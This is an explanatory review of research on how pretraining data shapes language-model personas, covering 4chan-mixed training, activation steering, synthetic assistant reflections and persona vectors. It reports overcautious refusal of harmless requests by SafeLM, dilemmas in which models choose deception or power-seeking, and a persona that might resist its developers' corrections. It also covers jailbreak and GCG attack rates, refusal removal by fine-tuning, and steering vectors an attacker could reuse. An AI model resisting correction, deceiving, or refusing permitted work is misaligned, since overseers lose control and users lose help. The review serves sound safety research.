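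Li and colleagues present this as an extension of *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo and colleagues, 2025). That paper studied how the frequency of facts in pretraining data relates to whether a model represents a factual relation, such as the one between a country and its capital, in a simple linear form. Personality traits may or may not follow the same pattern.

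If they do, conversation would matter because of the traits it contains. Sarcasm, flattery and bullying presumably appear more often in forum threads than in encyclopaedia articles. More threads would give the model more examples of each trait, which might perhaps produce a cleaner direction along which an engineer or an attacker could steer the model.

### Adding 4chan to clean web text

Li and colleagues then trained a real language model, Olmo-1B, on mixtures of C4 and 4chan posts. Olmo-1B is an open model with about 1 billion parameters. C4 is a filtered crawl of the web with very little toxic text, and 4chan is an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The researchers kept the amount of C4 constant, added 4chan posts in steps of 5%, up to 25%, and trained two models on each mix.

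Unlike DatologyAI's design, this one added 4chan posts without removing other data. But the models with more 4chan also trained on more text overall, from 20.1 billion tokens up to 25.7 billion. To check whether this affected general ability, Li and colleagues compared models trained on equal numbers of tokens on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Accuracy was 31.2% with no 4chan and 32.8% with 20%, so the toxic posts did no obvious harm. They report no equivalent check for their steering results.

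Models trained on more 4chan data were better at recognising toxic statements. Consistent with this, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre and colleagues, 2023), which Li and colleagues cite, reports that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models worse at identifying toxicity and at most kinds of question answering.

To see how the models represented toxicity, Li and colleagues trained a separate simple classifier for each of Olmo-1B's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text. Each classifier used only its head's activations to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the 25% model than in the clean one (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). This difference is small, but the 25% model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which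 are the heads their steering method uses.

Entanglement was not measured in these models. Its formula compares a feature with every other feature, and nobody has a complete list of features for a real language model. Applying the toy network's findings to Olmo-1B therefore depends on classifier accuracy, which is related to entanglement but not the same.

### Toxicity before and after steering

Li and colleagues used inference-time intervention, a form of activation steering. It selects the 30 attention heads whose classifiers are most accurate and shifts their activations away from toxicity as the model generates text. The researchers tried three steering strengths and, separately, a prompt telling the model to be respectful and unbiased.

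The researchers gave the models 3,000 text openings from each of two test sets. ToxiGen contains statements about minority groups, and RealToxicityPrompts contains unfinished sentences chosen because an older model tended to finish them offensively. An automatic rater, the Perspective API, scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for toxicity. The researchers also measured the models' loss, or prediction error, on ordinary web text. A rise in loss means the intervention has damaged the model's general command of language.

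| Intervention | ToxiGen, clean model | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean model | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean model | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
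| Strong steering | 19.82 | **2.63** | 13.33 | **7.11** | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model with 10% 4chan data in its pretraining mix was more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering reversed the order, lowering the 4chan model's ToxiGen score by 33 points and the clean model's by only 5.

Weak steering removed 67% of the 4chan model's toxicity, compared with 12% of the clean model's. Measuring the drop in points exaggerates the 4chan model's improvement because it started out more toxic. But its higher starting toxicity can't explain why it also ended up less toxic than the clean model.

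The prompt had a similar effect, which may be the more interesting result because anyone can write a prompt. On RealToxicityPrompts, asking the clean model to be respectful barely changed its toxicity score, while the same request lowered the 4chan model's score by 21 points. Speaker inference would explain this difference. A model trained on a lot of both 4chan and clean text has had many examples from which to learn to distinguish the two kinds of writer, so a short instruction may be enough to switch its predictions from one kind to the other.

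The steering results look less dramatic alongside the changes in loss. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61 and the clean model's by 0.28. Assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 46% in the 4chan model and 24% in the clean one. Perhaps the same nominal steering strength had a larger overall effect on the 4chan model.

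A fairer comparison uses settings that raised the loss to similar levels, which were medium steering for the 4chan model (2.85) and strong steering for the clean model (2.88). At these settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen, at 8.19 against 19.82, while the clean model was slightly less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, at 13.33 against 14.28. With weaker steering, the 4chan model was less toxic on both tests. The 4chan model was therefore easier to steer, but how much easier depends heavily on the test and the strength of the steering.

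### Past 10%, and after further training

As the share of 4chan data rose from 0% to 20%, the unsteered models became steadily more toxic. The steered models became less toxic up to 10% and then more toxic again, but they remained less toxic than the clean model. Li and colleagues call 10% the best amount for models of this size and advise developers to find their own figure by experiment.

Their explanation doesn't fully account for this reversal. The models kept getting better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan rose, so if a better representation were all that mattered, steering should have kept improving too. One possible reason, which Li and colleagues didn't test, is that steering of a fixed strength has more to overcome in a model that starts out more toxic. In the equation from Bigelow and colleagues, a larger share of 4chan could raise both the starting odds of a toxic speaker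 and the effect of steering, and past some point the starting odds might grow faster than the effect.

They also put the models through two common kinds of post-training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

| Share of 4chan | ToxiGen after fine-tuning | ToxiGen after DPO | RealToxicityPrompts after DPO |
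|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 27.45 | **13.02** |
| 15% | 37.45 | **26.88** | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

Fine-tuning brought every model to about the same level. The 4chan models dropped further, but they ended less than two points below the clean one. DPO had a much larger effect, taking 22 points off the 10% model's ToxiGen score but only 2.5 off the clean model's, with hardly any difference in loss between the two. This is probably the paper's strongest evidence on whether pretraining data affects how far later training can move a trait, because the benefit did not come with the damage that strong steering caused.

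All of these interventions were meant to make the model less toxic. Li and colleagues did not steer any model towards toxicity, as an attacker might. They also did not check how quickly further training could undo the effect of DPO, although their work started from earlier research which found that DPO bypasses a model's toxic mechanisms without removing them.

The closest test used GCG, an automated attack that uses access to a model's internals to search for prompts that draw out harmful text. On 200 harmful requests without steering, it succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the model trained with 10% 4chan data. The toxic data barely raised the success rate, but both models were already so vulnerable that a difference would have been hard to see. With strong steering as a defence, the attack succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against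 the 4chan model. That gap is 15 requests out of 200 and could be due to chance.

### Toxic posts or conversational posts

4chan posts are toxic, and they are also conversational because people write them in reply to each other. Adding them increases both kinds of text, so the Olmo-1B runs cannot show which property made the models easier to steer. The posts also come from three and a half years of a single board devoted to "politically incorrect" talk, which has its own slang and obsessions.

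Toxicity is the simpler explanation. It is the trait that became easier to change, and 4chan supplied many examples of it. The toy experiment produced its effect only by making a feature more common, in an artificial language with no speakers. If this explanation is right, adding ten billion tokens of courteous customer service chat would give a developer little control over malice, because those chats contain so few examples of it.

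Conversation could still have contributed. When one person in a thread is abusive and another objects, a model has to distinguish the two speakers to predict the next post. How much the models were trained to do this depends on how Li and colleagues assembled the posts into documents, which they do not describe. If each post was a separate document, the training data contained posts by angry people but few exchanges between them.

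A comparison in the same paper suggests that description can provide some of the benefit without extra toxic text. Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) proposed placing a plain sentence before pretraining text to label it as toxic or non-toxic, then prompting the trained model with the non-toxic label. In Li and colleagues' tests, this method gave a ToxiGen score of 18.99, against 32.12 for the clean model with an ordinary request to be respectful. This roughly fits the idea that narration teaches a model about speakers by stating what they are like. On RealToxicityPrompts, though, the labels barely helped (30.09 against 31.00), so the benefit may depend on how closely the test resembles the labelled text.

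Two further sets of runs would distinguish between the explanations. One would add the same quantity of polite forum threads to C4, and the other would add toxic text by single authors, such as abusive blog posts. If the polite threads also made toxicity easier to steer, turn-taking would explain part of the effect. If only the single-author toxic text did, the share of dialogue would matter only as a rough indicator of which traits the data contains.

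Even then, the result would concern one trait, toxicity, and not a whole persona. Li and colleagues scored how offensive the model's continuations were, but did not test whether it still claimed to be the same speaker or whether its other traits changed along with its toxicity. Most of their measurements also come from base models, not assistants.

The effect may be smaller in large models, which train on so much text that even a small share of dialogue can contain many examples. One per cent of a five-trillion-token corpus is 50 billion tokens, almost twice as much text as the largest of these runs used in total. That may be enough if a model needs a certain number of examples to represent a trait cleanly. But if the proportion matters, because features share limited space in the model, the dialogue share could have an effect at any size. In the Olmo-1B runs, the number and proportion of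 toxic posts rose together, so the results fit either explanation.

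## Pretraining runs that add one consistent assistant voice

In experiments published in August 2026, Minder and colleagues added short comments by an invented assistant to about a tenth of the pretraining documents, a method they call Synthetic Persona Pretraining. The assistant always judges what it has read by the same values. This adds one consistent speaker to the data, whereas adding 4chan posts to web text adds thousands of anonymous ones. If models learn a stable persona by reading a lot of one consistent speaker, the comments should change the finished assistant even though the amount of dialogue stays the same.

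### Writing the assistant into web text

The assistant's values come from a written constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as dignity, honesty and the use of power. One article rules out influencing people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses.

An automatic classifier rated every document in the corpus for harm on a scale from 0 to 5. Minder and colleagues selected every document that scored 3 or more and a random sample of lower-scoring documents with the same total length, for 51.4 million documents in total. They included the lower-scoring documents so that the assistant's voice would not appear only alongside harmful text.

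Another language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, then read each of these documents up to a random point and wrote a first-person reflection on it, citing the relevant articles by number. The reflections average 53 tokens, or a couple of sentences. For a recipe or a maths page, the model was told to write one very short sentence.

Each reflection comes after a special marker. The model is trained to predict the reflection but not the marker, so it learns what this speaker says without learning to interrupt. The document then continues as though the reflection weren't there. The researchers also prevented the model from using the reflection to predict the rest of the document.

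The reflections total 2.7 billion tokens, about 0.55% of the 500 billion used to train the main models, which have 3 billion parameters. The smaller models have 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens.

In post-training, the same marker comes before the assistant's replies. The training set has 300,000 prompts with one reply each. Most of the prompts are ordinary requests from chatbot logs, and a tenth are about safety. Qwen wrote these replies too, following the same constitution, so the assistant in post-training sounds like the commentator from pretraining.

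The researchers trained five versions at each size.

| Version | What changed in pretraining |
|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing |
| Filtered | The model did not learn from documents that scored 3 or more for harm |
| Early | Reflections appeared throughout |
| Late | The same reflections appeared only in midtraining |
| Early and late | Reflections appeared throughout, and again in midtraining |

All five versions went through the same post-training. The early and late versions learned from the same tokens, although the late version took more training steps to get through them. A difference between these two should therefore come mostly from timing.

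### A monologue beside the text

The dialogue share hardly varies in these runs. The plain and early versions are trained on the same forum threads, novels and subtitles. The early version is also trained on the assistant's comments, but nobody in the documents replies to them, so they add no turn-taking. The experiment tests whether having one consistent speaker matters, and provides very little evidence about the effect of dialogue.

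In particular, it can't show what would happen if the pretraining data included users who argued with the assistant or asked it to be somebody else. The persona might become harder to manipulate if the assistant in the data always held its ground. If the assistant gave in whenever a user pushed, the model might learn to do the same.

### Early and late reflections

To check whether the models had learned the constitution, Minder and colleagues wrote 678 questions that each offer four reasonable-looking actions, only one of which fits it. In one question, a town wants more households to compost food scraps. The right answer is to publish the real landfill figures and let people decide. The wrong answers include enrolling everyone automatically and shaming households that refuse. The early 3B model chose correctly 66.7% of the time and the plain one 55.2%. Guessing would give 25%.

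They also used an existing set of two-choice dilemmas about AI systems, in which at least one choice involves something like deception or seeking power. Nothing in the training data targeted these dilemmas. An audit found that only 42.8% of the labels for risky behaviour were clearly correct, so the researchers scored only the dilemmas with correct labels. (The ranking of the models was the same with the original labels.)

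The table shows by how many percentage points the early version did better than the plain and late versions.

| Test | Over plain, 1.7B | Over plain, 3B | Over late, 1.7B | Over late, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All constitution questions | 11 | 11.5 | 9 | similar |
| The 217 hardest questions | 6 | 18 | 7 | 14 |
| Dilemmas | 2 | 18 | 4 | 19 |

Early reflections changed the 3B model's choices in the dilemmas a lot, while late reflections barely changed them. This is good evidence that the timing of persona text can matter as well as its quantity.

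The early version's advantage also grew with model size on the harder tests. Minder and colleagues take this as a reason to expect more from larger models, which seems optimistic with only two sizes. The small models scored between 26% and 37% on the constitution questions, so some barely did better than chance. A test that a model can hardly answer reveals little about its values, and part of the growth may come from the larger models being able to do the test.

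The result reversed on dilemmas about whether an AI should resist people who want to change its behaviour or goals, where the plain model made the fewest risky choices. This is only one category, so the reversal could be chance, but it is the category closest to persona manipulation. A persona that holds its values more firmly might resist its own developers as well as attackers.

### Jailbreaks depended more on the replies

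The results for jailbreaks are quite different. Across eight sets of attacks, every version with reflections gave harmful answers less often than the plain and filtered versions, but late reflections worked at least as well as early ones. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to the reflections strengthens the refusals the model learns in post-training.

The choice of post-training replies affected attack success more than the reflections did. Average attack success across the five versions of the 1.7B model ranged from 13.9% to 19.4% after post-training on Qwen's rewritten replies, and from 35.1% to 43.7% after post-training on the original replies to the same prompts. In the 3B model with both early and late reflections, switching from the rewritten to the original replies raised average attack success from 12% to 39%.

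The attacks most relevant to personas tell the model to play an unrestricted character. The researchers combined 16 popular role-play prompts with 100 harmful requests, and fewer than 1% of these attacks succeeded on average across the five versions. This low rate is reassuring, but it is useless for comparing the versions because it leaves almost no room for reflections to make a model safer. The test also doesn't show how readily the models would take on a harmless new character, since the score counts only harmful answers.

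### Persona binding

The finished assistant will not necessarily use a persona installed in pretraining. Persona binding has to connect the two, and results from Minder and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit depends on this binding.

Before post-training, the early and plain 3B models scored similarly. They got 52.1% and 49.3% on the constitution questions, a difference that could easily be chance, and were 2.8 points apart on the dilemmas. After identical post-training, the gaps were 11.5 points on the constitution questions and 18.2 on the dilemmas. The gaps were smaller before post-training possibly because the researchers gave the base models the questions as plain text. The early model may have learned how the assistant would answer but had no cue that the assistant was speaking.

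They varied the post-training to find out what makes the connection. The early model's large advantage on the dilemmas did not appear when post-training used the original replies instead of the rewritten ones. Using the pretraining marker in post-training had only a small effect.

This weakens the argument that chat-like text in pretraining helps connect a persona to the assistant. In an earlier blog post about the 1.7B models, the same team reported that the benefits disappeared if post-training used a different marker. The later results suggest that it matters more whether the assistant's replies resemble what the persona used to say.

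In a separate test, the researchers looked for things the assistant could have learned only in pretraining. For each of five articles of the constitution, they removed every post-training example that cited the article, then gave the model prompts that called for it. On average, the early model still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate. The plain model never cited it because it had never seen the article.

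So the assistant draws on the pretraining persona for things that post-training left out. But citing an article by number is a habit of speech, and a model could keep the habit without acting on the value behind it. The model also made about four fifths fewer citations than usual, which suggests that post-training strongly influences which parts of the persona survive.

### First person and third person

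Comparing first-person and third-person reflections is perhaps the most direct test of whether a speaker matters. Qwen wrote each reflection in both forms, with the same substance and citations. The first-person form uses "I", while the third-person form might describe what "the reader" notices. Minder and colleagues trained 1.7B models on each form.

The model trained with third-person reflections did about as well as the plain model on the constitution questions and only slightly better at resisting jailbreaks. Replacing the reflections with short summaries of the documents gave much the same result, so adding well-written text about values was not enough to improve either measure much.

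The model may have learned a persona from the first-person reflections because they showed someone speaking for themselves. Or the reflections may have worked because the post-training replies were also in the first person, which made binding easier. Giving each model post-training replies in the same grammatical person as its reflections would help separate these explanations.

Models with reflections only on harmful documents, or only on harmless ones, did worse on the constitution questions and the jailbreaks than models with reflections on both kinds of document. This fits the idea that a persona becomes more robust when a model sees the same speaker respond to many kinds of text. However, each comparison rests on a single training run at the smaller model size, where all the scores fell within a narrow range.

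### Describing an assistant from outside

Third-person text can have a large effect if it is about AI systems. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens in midtraining. In some runs, about 1% of the data was synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, mostly in forms such as news articles, research papers and plot summaries. The AI behaves well in one set of documents and deceives people or seeks power in the other.

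The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action on questions whose scenarios the synthetic documents had covered. The post-training scores are for prompts that didn't describe the assistant.

| Change to the data | Stage | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.7% | 34.9% |
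| Text about AI filtered out | Throughout | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | Throughout | 9.2% | **13.2%** |
| Well-behaved AIs added | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | Final 1% only | **0.9%** | 15.2% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | Final 1% only | 73.5% | 45.7% |

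The documents about well-behaved AIs also worked on new topics. The base model's rate fell from 40% to 6% on questions from textbooks, which had no matching documents.

This is compatible with the failure of third-person reflections, which described a reader's thoughts about a web page but did not identify the reader as an AI assistant. The documents from Tice and colleagues explicitly describe how AI systems behave, and the test prompt identifies the model as one. A model can evidently learn about a character from descriptions if it can connect them to the character it is playing.

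In the base models, late documents had more effect than documents spread throughout pretraining, even though the late runs used about a tenth as many. After post-training, the model that saw such documents throughout pretraining retained its good behaviour best. This partly agrees with the results for early reflections. But Tice and colleagues changed the number of documents along with the timing, and documents in the final 1% did almost as well, so their runs are weaker evidence that an early start is necessary.

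The model that read about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining is the most interesting for the question of manipulation. Post-training lowered its rate of bad choices by 24 points, compared with 10 for the unmodified model, and it ended up better behaved than the unmodified model. Tice and colleagues cite the 4chan experiments as a possible explanation, since more exposure to a bad trait also made it easier to train away there. However, models that read such documents only late in training stayed worse than the unmodified model, even though they also improved a lot in post-training. The rate of bad choices in the model that read them throughout had also dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, and the researchers could not find a reason.

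Their figures also allow a rough check on the effect of prompting. Changing the system prompt from "You are an AI assistant" to one that also calls the assistant helpful, honest and harmless cut the unmodified model's bad choices by about a fifth, from 41.0% to 33.5%. In the model that had read about good AIs throughout, the same change cut them by a quarter, from 12.4% to 9.3%. Given the uncertainty in each figure, these results don't show that the added documents made the assistant more or less responsive to this prompt. They did not test a prompt that pushed the models towards bad behaviour.

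The added documents changed the assistant's behavior in dangerous situations much more than its general personality. Its scores on Big Five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, barely changed.

Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, rewriting public-domain novels to include a kindly AI. Huckleberry Finn, for instance, gets a cheerful and loyal AI companion. In another set of 28,872 stories, the virtuous character was named only by a special marker. Both sets had much less effect than the factual-sounding documents. The researchers suggest that this is because much of the text in the stories is plot and scenery, and because the situations in them were unlike those in the test.

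When told that it was the character with the marker, the model made fewer bad choices than the unmodified model. But the models trained on stories also had text about AI filtered out of their data, which reduces bad choices by itself, so the persona may not be the cause. These results are some evidence against the idea that fiction teaches a persona as effectively as other text does, at least for models of this size.

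### Removing bad text instead of adding a good voice

Filtering had little effect in Minder and colleagues' experiments. The filtered models ranked values similarly to the plain ones, with learning and creativity at the top, while the 3B models with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice highest. On the constitution questions, the filtered 1.7B model scored 30% and the plain one 26%.

The filter was crude, though. When a stronger model rechecked 975 documents that the classifier had given the highest harm score, it confirmed that score for only 2.7% and rated 61% as harmless. The false alarms included safety data sheets and computer code. This hardly matters for the reflections, because a harmless page just gets an unnecessary comment. But the filtered models were trained without a lot of harmless text, so they are a poor test of what would happen if a developer removed only the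 harmful material.

Tice and colleagues filtered for a different purpose, removing documents about AI systems, good or bad, and stories about hostile robots and similar beings. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and reduced bad choices in the base model from 45% to 31%, but only a small advantage remained after post-training. On personality tests, the filtered model's answers were closer to random. The researchers think it had not learned well how an AI system should behave. Filtering may therefore have prevented the model from learning an assistant persona in pretraining, leaving post-training to supply one.

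*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) filtered web text, rewrote unsafe documents as safer ones, added examples of refusals and moral education, and marked harmful text with a special token. Minder and colleagues compared the resulting model, SafeLM, with their own 1.7B models. SafeLM resisted jailbreaks better, but it refused 33.2% of harmless requests, about twice as many as their models did, and had the lowest score on the constitution questions.

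The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining methods, because SafeLM was also trained on ten times as much text and had different post-training. When the researchers applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, its refusal rate on harmless requests fell to 17.3% and jailbreaks succeeded more often. Much of SafeLM's caution therefore seems to come from its post-training. SafeLM also combines several methods, so it is hard to tell what each one contributed to the persona.

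### What further training undid

A persona that survives ordinary post-training may still change if the model is trained further. Minder and colleagues trained their finished 3B models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching, none of which were designed to change the assistant's values. All the models did worse on the constitution questions and the dilemmas, but those with early reflections still scored higher than the others.

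Refusals weakened much more. About 2% of direct harmful requests succeeded before the chemistry training, and between 20% and 60% did afterwards, depending on the model. Early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples, equal to about 5% of the number of chemistry examples, brought the success rate back to around 2% and restored most of the lost performance on values. For a developer, this is probably more useful than anything in the pretraining data, since it needs few extra examples and worked for every version. It won't stop someone who has a copy of the model and wants to change it, because they can leave the safety examples out.

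Tice and colleagues found more durable effects. When they trained their finished models on another 1.9 million conversations about programming and multiple-choice questions, the rates of bad choices stayed about the same. This was a milder test, because both kinds of data resembled what the models had already seen. Their documents about good AIs did not help prevent models from becoming malicious in general after narrow training on something bad, such as insecure code. So the best evidence that a persona lasts comes from further training that was not meant to change it.

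Minder and colleagues also interfered with their finished models in two other ways, which again weakened the models' refusals more than their values. Every version became much more willing to answer harmful requests, especially the versions with reflections. The early versions still did better than the others on the constitution questions and dilemmas.

They suggest that the more clearly a model represents harmful behaviour internally, the easier that representation may be for an attacker to target. This would fit the 4chan results, where better detection of toxicity accompanied easier steering, at least up to a point. A consistent assistant voice might therefore make a persona's values harder to change but its refusals easier to remove for anyone with access to the model's internals.

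### Easy tests and single runs

The blog post about the 1.7B models claimed that early reflections made models safer against jailbreaks than late ones. A reader objected that the post had no error bars and that the difference did not look statistically significant. The claim also depended heavily on one set of attacks that never succeeded against the plain model and succeeded 6% of the time against the late one. With success rates so close to zero, the reader thought the difference might be noise.

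The team added error bars and acknowledged that some of them overlapped. They defended using the worst result across all the attacks, arguing that a model with one reliable weakness isn't safe, but they agreed that the tests were too easy and said they were looking for better ones. The reader seems to have been right, because in the full paper, which uses more attacks and adds the 3B models, late reflections protect against jailbreaks at least as well as early ones. The evidence for starting early now comes from the constitution questions and the dilemmas.

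The post warned that its models were small, and 3 billion parameters is still far below the size of a commercial assistant. The paper's error bars cover only the choice of test questions. They don't show how much the results would change after retraining the same model from a different random start, which neither team did. Tice and colleagues estimated that each of their models cost about $35,000, so even a few repeats would have been expensive.

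Neither team tried to talk a model out of its identity, but the models from Minder and colleagues could be used to test this. About a tenth of the reflections mention a fact about the assistant, such as its name or university, and some of the post-training replies give its name as Cato. The team planned to test these facts but dropped the idea. Another researcher could try to persuade each released model that it has a different name. The plain version was trained on the name only in post-training, so comparing it with the early version would show whether pretraining on reflections in the same voice made the identity harder to change.

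## How persona representations form during pretraining

Minder et al. and Tice et al. changed the pretraining data and judged the finished models by their answers. Other researchers have left the data unchanged and looked for personas inside the models, in one case at many points during pretraining. Their measurements show how early a model can represent a trait such as malice and how much of that representation survives post-training, but they show much less about which text the model learned the trait from.

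### Extracting and adding a persona vector

Anthropic first extracted persona vectors from two chat models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A system prompt can tell a chat model to be malicious or harmless, which gives researchers two sets of answers to compare. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues adapted the method. They described a man called Alex as either cruel or kind, added the start of a sentence, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet", and had the model continue the text.

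For each trait they combined 20 situations with five pairs of descriptions. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated the continuations, and the researchers kept only the coherent ones that showed the intended character. They then recorded the model's activations at one layer and calculated

v = h⁺ − h⁻

where h⁺ is the average activation over continuations that show the trait, h⁻ is the average over those that show its opposite, and v is the persona vector. Topics and grammar that both sets share should mostly cancel out.

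To steer a model, they changed its activation h at the same layer as it wrote each new token:

h ← h + c · μ · v ÷ ‖v‖

Dividing v by its length, ‖v‖, leaves only its direction. μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and c is the strength of the steering. If μ is 100 and c is 0.5, the model's activation moves 50 units in the direction of the trait. The setting for "evil" in Olmo 3 was c = 0.5, which is strong. Steering like this can make a model less capable, as happened when Anthropic weakened bad traits in fine-tuned models by steering away from them.

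Any large disturbance might make a model write strange things, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested random directions of the same size and vectors calculated from the same continuations with the labels shuffled. The real vectors changed the trait scores three to ten times as much as these controls did.

### Seventeen snapshots of one model

The Allen Institute published copies of Olmo 3 7B saved throughout its training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues took 17 of these checkpoints, from 4.2 billion tokens to 6.1 trillion, and tried to extract vectors for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. Before that, the model's text was incoherent or didn't show the trait. A representation may exist earlier, since this method can't find one until the model can write coherent text that shows the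 trait.

After 21 billion tokens, when the model was still crude, the researchers had it continue a sentence about how Alex would deal with business competitors. Without steering, Alex would make things that nobody else could. With the "evil" vector, he concluded that he could only get rid of his competitors by killing them.

The traits developed at different speeds. The evil trait had close to its full effect almost as soon as it appeared, while humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The researchers think this is because malice is simple and common online, and humor takes more skill. That explanation would fit the 4chan experiments, which linked how common a trait is to how easily it can be steered, but the researchers did not count how often any trait appeared in Olmo 3's data.

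Because the vector starts to form so early, the proportion of dialogue may matter less than the total amount. If Olmo 3's data resemble the web text that Wettig and colleagues measured, the first 13 billion tokens contained roughly 0.6 to 1.7 billion tokens of conversation. A corpus with a tenth of that share would supply the same amount after 130 billion tokens, about 2% of the way through training. So if a model only needs enough examples of a simple trait, a lower share of dialogue would delay the vector slightly and make little difference to the finished model.

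The vectors kept changing after they appeared. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those at the end of pretraining, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The kind of evil also changed, and continuations written for the later vectors contained more sadism, meaning harm done for pleasure.

Olmo 3 also became better at playing these characters when the text described them, but its response to steering did not improve at the same pace. Some vectors from checkpoints that rarely expressed a trait worked as well as vectors from later checkpoints. More dialogue in the data could therefore make a model respond better to prompts without making activation steering more effective.

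The last few checkpoints are a rough natural experiment, because they seem to cover midtraining, when about a fifth of the data was synthetic question-and-answer or instruction text. The vectors hardly changed direction during this period. This is only weak evidence that chat-like text does not reorganise the traits, because midtraining was less than 2% of the total and its learning rate was falling. A model's traits could also become easier to move without their directions changing. All the earlier checkpoints learned from the same mix, so comparing them shows the effect of more training but not of more dialogue.

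### From base model to chat model

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also added vectors from the base model to versions of Olmo 3 saved after each stage of post-training. Even vectors from very early in pretraining changed the finished assistant's traits, and later ones had a larger effect.

Supervised fine-tuning reduced only the effect of the "impolite" vector, probably because the example answers were polite. The effects of the "evil" and "sycophantic" vectors fell mainly during preference training with DPO. In the 4chan experiments, DPO had also reduced toxicity more than supervised fine-tuning did. A final stage of reinforcement learning made little further difference.

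The researchers showed that directions for four traits survive post-training. Their conclusion that pretraining sets the persona and "post-training only tunes its volume" seems too strong for what they tested, because they did not show that pretraining determines which traits the assistant normally has or whether the assistant keeps its identity under pressure. The result is still useful to someone who wants to manipulate a chat model, because a vector extracted from a public base model may work on the assistant built from it.

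A replication on Apertus 8B, a multilingual model with different training data, produced much the same pattern, with some exceptions. Persona vectors already worked at its earliest public checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens (1.4% of pretraining), but the lack of earlier checkpoints makes it unclear whether they form as early as in Olmo 3. Apertus was easier to steer towards humor, and its post-training generally suppressed the vectors less, except for evil. Evil vectors from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the Apertus chat model, so vectors from early in pretraining do not always work on the chat model.

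### The same trait in three kinds of text

The comparison of "evil" vectors from descriptions, dialogue and narration is the part of this study most relevant to the question about dialogue. In the dialogues, a friend or colleague asks Alex for advice. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also made a combined vector from all three sets of text, tested the four vectors on prompts in each format, and repeated the comparison on Apertus.

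The table shows how many points each vector added to the average evil score, which runs from 0 to 100. Without steering, Olmo 3 scored below 2 in every format.

| Source of the vector | Olmo 3, description | Olmo 3, dialogue | Olmo 3, narration | Apertus, description | Apertus, dialogue | Apertus, narration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 | 25.9 | 14.5 | 14.8 |
| Dialogue | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 | 12.7 | 18.6 | 5.3 |
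| Narration | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 | 23.0 | 11.1 | 21.3 |
| All three | 9.0 | 20.1 | 8.3 | 21.2 | 15.6 | 16.5 |

The vectors mostly worked across formats, but the three original ones pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities all below 0.5. A model can apparently represent related versions of malice along different directions, any of which will make it behave worse.

In Olmo 3, the format of the test affected steering more than the source of the vector did. Steering added 18.8 to 25.5 points in dialogue, 7.7 to 11.2 in description and 3.7 to 8.3 in narration. But all these scores come from one model with a single share of dialogue in its pretraining data, so the differences reflect what the model was prompted to write.

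The prompts alone could easily produce the gap. In the dialogue test, somebody asks Alex what to do about a lost wallet, and Alex has to answer immediately, so one sentence of bad advice is enough to earn a high score. A story might open with a person discovering a flaw in a system, leaving the model only 64 tokens to reach something wicked. The judge's instructions also differed between formats. A model trained on very little dialogue might therefore show the same gap.

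Apertus was easiest to steer in description. Averaged over the four vectors, steering added 20.7 points in description, 14.9 in dialogue and 14.5 in narration, so models are not always easiest to steer in dialogue. These results don't show why the order differed from Olmo 3's, because the two models differ in their data, languages and training methods.

In both models, the dialogue vector had the least effect in narration. This may be because speech expresses malice in a way that doesn't carry over well to a narrator's prose. But the dialogue vector was also probably the noisiest, since only 14% of the dialogue samples passed the researchers' filter, compared with 72% of the descriptions. If they started with a hundred pairs, as in the main experiment, the vector averages only about fourteen of them.

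### Why the answers vary so much

Individual answers varied widely around these averages. The dialogue vector raised answers in dialogue by an average of 18.8 points, with a standard deviation of 29.3. Those figures would result if 29% of the answers rose by about 65 points and the rest didn't change, though the real distribution is surely messier.

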